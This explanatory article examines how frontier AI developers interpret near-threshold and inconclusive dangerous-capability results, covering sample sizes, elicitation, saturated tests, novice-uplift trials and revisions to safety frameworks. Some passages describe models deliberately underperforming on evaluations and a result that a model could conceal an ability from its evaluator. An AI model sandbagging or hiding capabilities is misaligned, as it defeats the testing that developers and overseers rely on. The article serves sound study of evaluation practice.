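# How AI developers judge near-threshold and inconclusive dangerous capability results

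## How does a test result become a decision about a dangerous capability?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for abilities that could help cause severe harm. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations, and most concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Several companies have published the capability levels at which they would add stricter protections, so a test result can affect when a company releases a model, who can use it, and how closely the company guards it.

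Suppose a company tests a new model on a few hundred virology questions, and it scores higher than its predecessor and almost as high as human experts. The company's policy requires stricter safeguards once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The score is near the level that staff had marked as worrying. The test only partly resembles the work of making a weapon, but someone at the company still has to decide which safeguards the model gets.

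### Evaluations, thresholds and frameworks

An evaluation consists of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a rule for scoring. A typical example appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025); a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The test has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol, describes what happens in the lab as a result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test, which gave OpenAI a human score to compare with the model's.

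A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stricter safeguards. That policy, which covers thresholds, tests and safeguards, is called a safety framework. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one by April 2025, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

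OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with 2021 tools. This wording dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. A model crosses the corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential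 for catastrophic damage.

Both definitions concern what a person with modest training could do in the world, and neither includes a test score. They depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Most evaluations, however, question the model without involving such a person.

Developers apply two kinds of safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by training it to refuse, blocking dangerous answers or monitoring accounts. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic calls its stricter measures of both kinds AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, they included classifiers that monitor conversations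 in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, along with more than 100 security controls.

### From score to safeguard

Developers go from a test score to a set of safeguards in roughly six steps. They often run several steps at once, or return to an earlier one when a result looks odd. A company can set the questions, the scoring rules and the number of attempts before anyone runs the model, but this determines only part of the process.

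| Step | Does fixing the tasks settle it? |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | Mostly. It yields a repeatable score, within sampling error |
| Judge whether the model performed at its best | Only in part. Better prompts or tools may exist |
| Combine results that disagree | No |
| Infer harm in the world | No |
| Compare with the threshold | Only where the developer has set a numerical trigger |
| Choose safeguards | No, though the framework narrows the choice |

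Fixing the tasks helps a lot at the first step. Two teams that run the same model in the same way should get nearly the same score, and nobody can quietly drop a question because the model did well on it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers also write down their scoring criteria and statistical analysis in advance, although flaws in a test often appear only once it is running. Scores still vary by chance because a model may answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals to reflect this, and warns that they can be too narrow for very small sets of questions. The intervals capture variation between attempts at the same problem but leave out some of the variation between problems.

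Testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They try different prompts, connect the model to tools, train it further on the subject, or use a version that rarely refuses. The number of attempts also affects the score. OpenAI's main measure on its hacking challenges in 2025 was whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries, and allowing only one try at each task would have given a lower score. After a poor result, the model may lack the skill, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, a possibility that developers now take seriously. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model could do in real use.

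According to the Frontier Model Forum, how hard developers try to draw out a model's capabilities in testing should depend on what realistic attackers would manage with their money and skill. It also suggests leaving room for techniques that outsiders discover after release. Deciding how much effort is enough therefore requires some forecasting of what attackers will do. Developers can also fall short of standards they already accept. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underrated its models was low. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about the tests rather than a test result.

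A test score can also overstate a model's ability. For example, a model with web access may look up an answer instead of working it out. Developers can therefore safely treat a score as a lower bound on ability only when nothing in the test inflates it.

By this point a developer has perhaps a dozen results, and they seldom all support the same conclusion. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and runs code for its user, scored above the average human baseline on one set of virology questions and below the PhD scientists on the protocol questions described earlier. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests measured different skills against different people, but they suggest different conclusions, and no fixed task list determines how much each should count. OpenAI's framework leaves the weighting to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence",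 which includes how sound each test was. A company could publish weights in advance, but it would then have to defend them.

The largest inference is from test performance to harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on someone's path to a harmful outcome. He cites two biological results that show how wide the gap can be. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, a little over half would have succeeded with the model.) In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a physical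 laboratory, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Both studies measured uplift directly by comparing a group that had the model with a group that did not. This comes closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, but the results still need interpreting. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a null result may reflect a small sample or a poor design, and that organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. The first problem can lead a study to understate the risk and the second can lead it to overstate the risk, and nobody knows by how much in a given study.

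Estimating risk from uplift requires other estimates, such as how many people might try and how often they would succeed outside a study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would try and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who thinks only 100 people would try would get a tenth of those figures from the same test results. The Forum reports no consensus on how to extrapolate from uplift to risk.

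The developer can now compare the evidence with the threshold. Its formal conclusion on whether the model has reached the threshold is called a determination. OpenAI partly links scores to thresholds by setting "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, which are performance levels chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If a model stays under all of them, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and stop there. If a model exceeds them, the panel can determine that it has crossed the capability threshold or ask for "deep dives", slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The panel makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive or the chief executive's designee decides. Anthropic no longer specifies in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a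 model has passed a threshold, because it says it cannot yet do so in advance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for release.

The determination guides the choice of safeguards but doesn't fully settle it. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Within a level, staff still have to work out how the harm could come about, pick a safeguard for each route and decide how well it must work. OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal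 determination, which is sensible given how long the earlier steps can take.

### Not reached, cannot rule out, reached

A developer can reach one of three conclusions about whether a model has reached a threshold. It may conclude that the model has not, as Anthropic did in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold concerning automated AI research. It may conclude that the model has, as OpenAI did in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, when it placed its model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Or it may conclude that it cannot rule this out, as OpenAI had for Astra a few weeks earlier.

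A framework specifies what follows if a model has reached a capability threshold and what follows if it has not. A finding of "cannot rule out" means the evidence does not establish which side of the threshold the model is on. More testing may resolve the matter, as it did for Astra, but only if there is time and the available tests can distinguish the two cases. Otherwise the company has to choose safeguards without knowing the model's level, based on how much uncertainty it will tolerate and which mistake it would rather make. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed it, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology two months later without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

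Developers will probably face more such decisions as their models approach thresholds. When a model is far below a threshold, a large measurement error matters little, and a few automated tests can be enough to conclude confidently that the model has not reached it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that, close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a meaningful step towards the dangerous capability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

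## Why can fixed tests still leave the answer open?

A developer can set its tasks, scoring rules and threshold in advance, keep to all of them, and still get an inconclusive result, meaning evidence too weak, noisy or contradictory to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Repeating the tests will resolve the statistical part of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from what the tests measure.

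### Too few trials

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% success on a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds in 12 of 30 runs, or 40%. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is roughly 23% to 59%. That interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

The same result and the same line can lead to opposite decisions, depending on which claim the developer has to prove. Suppose the developer may skip the stricter safeguards only after showing that the model is below the line. A model with a true success rate of 50% would get 12 or fewer successes about 18% of the time, which is too often to reject that rate by the usual 5% standard, so the safeguards go on. Now suppose the developer must add safeguards only after showing that the model is above the line. That would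 take 20 successes, so with 12 the safeguards stay off. By the 5% standard, 10 successes or fewer would show that the model is below the line, 20 or more would show that it is above, and anything from 11 to 19 would show neither.

The test may also fail to rule out a model whose true rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 40%, the model will score 10 or fewer in only about 29% of such tests. More runs would help a lot, since 120 successes in 300 would give an interval of about 34% to 46%, entirely below the threshold.

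*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. An evaluator sets a threshold rate p₀, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The paper gives exact tests for small samples to determine when that count justifies concluding that the true rate is below p₀, and curves showing how often a test of a given size will support that conclusion. It also gives a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

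Testing many capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one. If a model sat exactly at the threshold for each of 20 capabilities, a 5% standard would wrongly clear it on about one of them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this, which makes it harder to establish that any one capability is absent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, recommends limiting such corrections because they can hide real risks. Both recommendations guard against missing a danger, but they suit different claims. A stricter standard is the cautious choice when the claim to prove is that a model is safe. In an uplift study, the claim is usually that the model helps, so a stricter standard makes real help easier to overlook.

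Outsiders can't check any of this unless the developer tells them what it was trying to prove. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, how many runs they made and how uncertain the scores are.

### What a clean sheet shows

Sometimes the model never succeeds at all. This looks decisive, but it only puts a ceiling on the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sheet, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

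p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 9.5%. A model that succeeds almost one time in ten could therefore fail all 30. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving 10% here.

| Trials, all without success | Highest true rate still allowed | Chance that a model with a 1% rate gets this result | Chance that a model with a 0.1% rate does |
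|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | almost none | 12% |

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the success rate stays the same from one to the next, and that the scorer misses no successes. It also doesn't cover tasks unlike the ones in the test. Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 30 runs are five attempts at each of six tasks, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 runs carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and 10 trials without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. This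 estimate is rough, but positive correlation between attempts does reduce how much the runs reveal about the true rate.

How far should a clean sheet change anyone's mind? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate p₁, and under the other at an acceptable rate p₀, for instance half of p₁. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is the risky kind change by the factor

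Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A test with no failures multiplies the odds that the model is risky by a factor, Λ, and a factor of 1 means the result was no evidence. On a test with 520 prompts, the size of the popular public benchmark AdvBench, if a risky model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, a result with no failures lowers a 50% belief that the model is risky to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the same result lowers that belief only to about 44%.

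Kaur's main result is that any standard of evidence, combined with a limit on the number of trials, fixes a boundary rate. Clean trials within the limit can meet the standard only if the rate is above that boundary. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials and asks only that the evidence halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related harms fall below this, because nobody has good figures for how often they occur. The standard should also rise with the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean trials if the rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

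One trial of a better procedure can provide as much evidence as many trials of a weaker one. Suppose an expert campaign would extract harmful output from 90% of risky models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts would provide at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence about which kind the model is. Evaluators can only learn how well the procedure detects risky models by trying it on a model already known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing so. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

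Kaur counts harmful outputs, which depend on a model's willingness as well as its ability, so the figures don't transfer directly to capability thresholds. The value of repeated attempts also depends on who is making them. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. That is good enough for a hacker whose software reports when an attack has worked, but much less useful to a novice who has 100 laboratory protocols and no way to tell which one is right.

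### Scores that are only lower bounds

Even a very large test with no dangerous results describes the model only as the testers ran it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the standard example. On a test of software exploitation, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of vulnerability. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Repeating the original test would not have shown this, only narrowed the interval around 5%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, accordingly treats a score published without its elicitation method as a claim about a testing configuration.

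Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where testers only have to find more capabilities than attackers could. Testers' special access to the model gives them an advantage, although it lasts only while the weights stay secret. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet even this lower standard, and their doubts seem strongest when the attacker is a well-funded state. When the attacker is an amateur with a chatbot account, a serious effort by the developer's own staff can support a reasonable, if provisional, bound.

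The exception disappears if the model is holding back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator can may behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Pushing the model harder will not expose it, though a more discerning evaluator might. So any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. The result shows that such concealment is possible but does not estimate how often real models do it.

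A test score may understate what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls restricting access a rational hedge when a provider cannot put an upper limit on what others will get a model to do. It also recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the testing conditions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task, for systems with low enough capabilities. But it thinks confidence in these arguments should fall as results approach a threshold, where small errors matter most.

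### Saturated tests

For several years, developers could rule out biological risk by showing that a model did worse than human experts on difficult questions, because such a model was unlikely to give a novice much expert help. This method stopped working when models began to outscore the experts. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them or show that they are below a threshold.

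Models can approach expert scores within months of a test's release. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. A test can also stop providing reassurance well before models approach a perfect score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026. Although those models still got around four in ten questions wrong, nobody could use their scores to argue that they knew less than an expert.

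A high score on a fixed test leaves open whether a model is dangerous, although a low score was fairly good evidence that a model was below the threshold. Developers can write harder tests, but then they have to work out again what a low score would rule out. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough and that developers need controlled trials with human participants.

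### Tests that disagree

A developer with many results also has to combine them, and some cannot sensibly be added together. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, because a knowledgeable model may refuse to answer. A model that refuses nearly everything may still give a few very useful answers, so measuring only resistance can understate the risk. A score on one of the three does not determine the others, and the framework reports them separately.

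Disagreement can persist even when researchers measure uplift directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat internet-only experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The study was fairly small, with 10 people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming ones, and participants knew which group they were in, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

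The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A developer could therefore get a higher figure for the model alone than for a person using it on the same test, and the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are about the person using the model.

### The laboratory trial

Answering questions at a computer is a proxy for laboratory work, and a developer has to assume some connection between the two. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier, which tested this connection. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The organisers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model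 the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. The organisers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

That main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and it slightly favors the group without AI, the opposite of what uplift would produce.

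Someone arguing for less concern can cite this result as strong evidence. The trial is the largest of its kind, and it measured how people performed hands-on tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of about 27% with AI and 12% without. METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

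But the trial had only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean in the opposite direction from the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled the evidence in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes a modest hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling of the chance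 of success. The analysis also deserves less weight than the registered measure because they chose it after the low completion rates were apparent.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers who want to claim safety set a limit in advance and show that the effect falls within it, since a non-significant difference does not establish that there is no effect. The pooled estimate would fall within a limit of a threefold increase, but not within a limit of a doubling. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful, so the same interval can support either conclusion. This is the same problem as with the 12 successes in 30, except that here there is also no agreed limit.

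The reason AI helped so little is also disputed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, better chatbots may not remove it soon. The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out.

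Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of fragments and method that a person can make at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments at once and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, roughly double the 21% implied by the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

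This weakens the case that laboratory inexperience is a lasting barrier, though perhaps by less than readers might infer from the 41%. People who chose correctly at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench, and the rest might have failed there even if they had chosen correctly. Better advice is also not the same as measured uplift, because novices have to ask for it, recognise it and carry it out. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

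Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. It also left out teams of experts, whom METR considers much harder to study. A developer assessing a model in late 2026 would want a newer trial, but there is seldom time for one. Four new frontier models came out while Hong's trial was running. According to METR, developers usually have a few days to a few weeks from the end of training to a planned release. METR therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers rely on in between.

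## What do "not reached", "cannot rule out" and "treated as" commit a developer to?

A developer that runs out of time before the evidence is clear still has to publish a conclusion, and the meaning of that conclusion depends on what the developer had to prove. "Not reached" can mean that the developer showed the model to be below the threshold, or only that nobody showed it to be above.

In the earlier hacking example, 12 successes in 30 runs led to stricter safeguards if the developer had to show that the model was below the threshold, but not if it had to show that the model was above it.

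The other two phrases make weaker claims about the model. "Cannot rule out" expresses doubt but doesn't specify what the company will do about it. "Treated as" is a precautionary designation, which means the company will apply the safeguards of a higher level without having settled whether the model belongs there. To know what any of these phrases commits the company to, a reader needs the company's written rule for doubtful results, if it has one.

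### Anthropic's rule until February 2026

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic used to let a model keep the company's ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below every relevant threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need the level above those.

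The showing had four parts:

- Staff had to map the most likely and most serious ways in which people could misuse the model, and argue that they had missed no substantial one.
- They needed tests giving "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", and had to check that a poor score did not come from a flaw in the test.
- They had to try to draw out the skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without the safety training that might hide them.
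- They had to forecast, informally, how far scores would rise before the next full round of tests.

A model below the threshold on the day of the test could still fail, because Anthropic also had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold later, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. The company wanted this margin because someone might steal the model, or modify it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing.

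Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it expected a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out that its models had reached a threshold, even though they were not demonstrably close to it. So when Anthropic applied this rule, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a reader could infer very little about the model's actual ability.

The rule was less demanding in some places. Anthropic had to run the full assessment only on a "notably more capable" model, meaning one with a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune models. If a model met neither condition, Anthropic had no duty to test further and the earlier conclusion stood. For the two thresholds on AI research, Anthropic at first had to show only that a model could not carry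 out a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had made its case, so the company itself judged how much doubt there was.

Under Anthropic's written policy, if the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security, and it could not train models of comparable ability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these measures only rarely. All of them applied both to a model that had plainly crossed the threshold and to one for which Anthropic merely could not rule that out.

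On February 10, 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it was becoming hard to show that a model was below this threshold, and Anthropic did not want to rely on the finding alone. A model over the threshold would have required a written case on the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic did much of that work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

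### What version 3 put in its place

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and contains no counterpart to the "act as though" rule. The threshold for automated AI research counts as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

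Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff had to write an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead commits to putting significant effort into investigating "the case for risk". If that investigation is inconclusive, the policy has no general rule for whether to treat the threshold as reached. "Not reached" now means that Anthropic does not believe, on the evidence it has, that the model has crossed the threshold.

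Some threshold definitions keep part of the old caution. The misaligned AI threshold covers systems so widely relied on, and with so much access, that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later. A system therefore reaches this threshold if Anthropic cannot rule that out. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, have no such wording and depend on what a model can do. For the automated AI research threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that the pace of AI progress has doubled, but need only find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The burden of proof for "not reached" therefore differs between thresholds in the same policy.

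Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also changed what follows from a finding by separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and later versions keep the split. The recommendations put the burden of proof on developers. Once a model can help novices make known weapons, for example, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. But this applies only after the model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not, because if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

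If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. This is more modest than the matching industry recommendation, which is for security that would hold even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay development only when a model has reached the automated AI research threshold and the company either has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can argue convincingly that their own models are safe. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

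In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged, for example, that the model had reached CB-1 but "falls short" of CB-2. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model. Under the old rule, enough uncertainty would have prevented Anthropic from showing that the model was well below the threshold, and stricter safeguards would have followed, whereas the current policy allows Anthropic to proceed while stating its uncertainty.

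In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that it is unclear what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that CB-2 had been reached. The objection has merit because the policy no longer has a default for unclear evidence.

 

There is still a case for the change. As dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out, the old rule would have put every new model under the next level's safeguards, whether or not the risk called for them, and a company that could not build those safeguards would have had to stop. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on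 self-reporting. This reliance matters more without the old default, because outsiders can no longer hold the company to that default and have to assess the company's reasoning instead.

### A factor of 1.97

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that marks its automated AI research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

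Zinner (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. If it is plausible that a model has crossed a threshold, nobody has ruled that out, and a rule like version 2.2's would have obliged Anthropic to act as though it had, whereas under version 3.4 leaning towards "not crossed" is enough.

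On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a regulatory filing that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

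Allowing expectations to count is cautious in one respect, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. A company that waits for benchmarks will act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of what it published.

It is also unclear which obligations the November finding triggers. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. The November finding is about expected models, so it may not make any existing model "highly capable". The policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

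### OpenAI's discretion

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives more discretion to the people who apply it. Scores under the indicative thresholds are enough for a "not High" finding, so that finding can rest on automated tests alone, without anything like Anthropic's old four-part showing. When scores are higher and a deep dive is also inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group relies on "holistic judgment", a standard that puts the burden of proof on neither side.

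In practice, OpenAI fills this gap with "treated as High", as it did for ChatGPT agent. Doubt about the Critical level is harder to handle this way because Critical safeguards must be in place during development. If OpenAI waits for certainty, part of development will have passed without them.

### Google DeepMind's earlier line

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For each one, the company runs early-warning evaluations with a lower alert threshold, set so that a model will trigger the alert before it reaches the critical level. A model that triggers the alert may reach the critical level before the next round of testing, but it has not necessarily reached it yet.

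Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the first level of cyber uplift, but Google concluded in its 2025 report on the model that it had not reached the critical level. Google thought that later revisions might reach that level within months, and said that it had sped up its work on safeguards.

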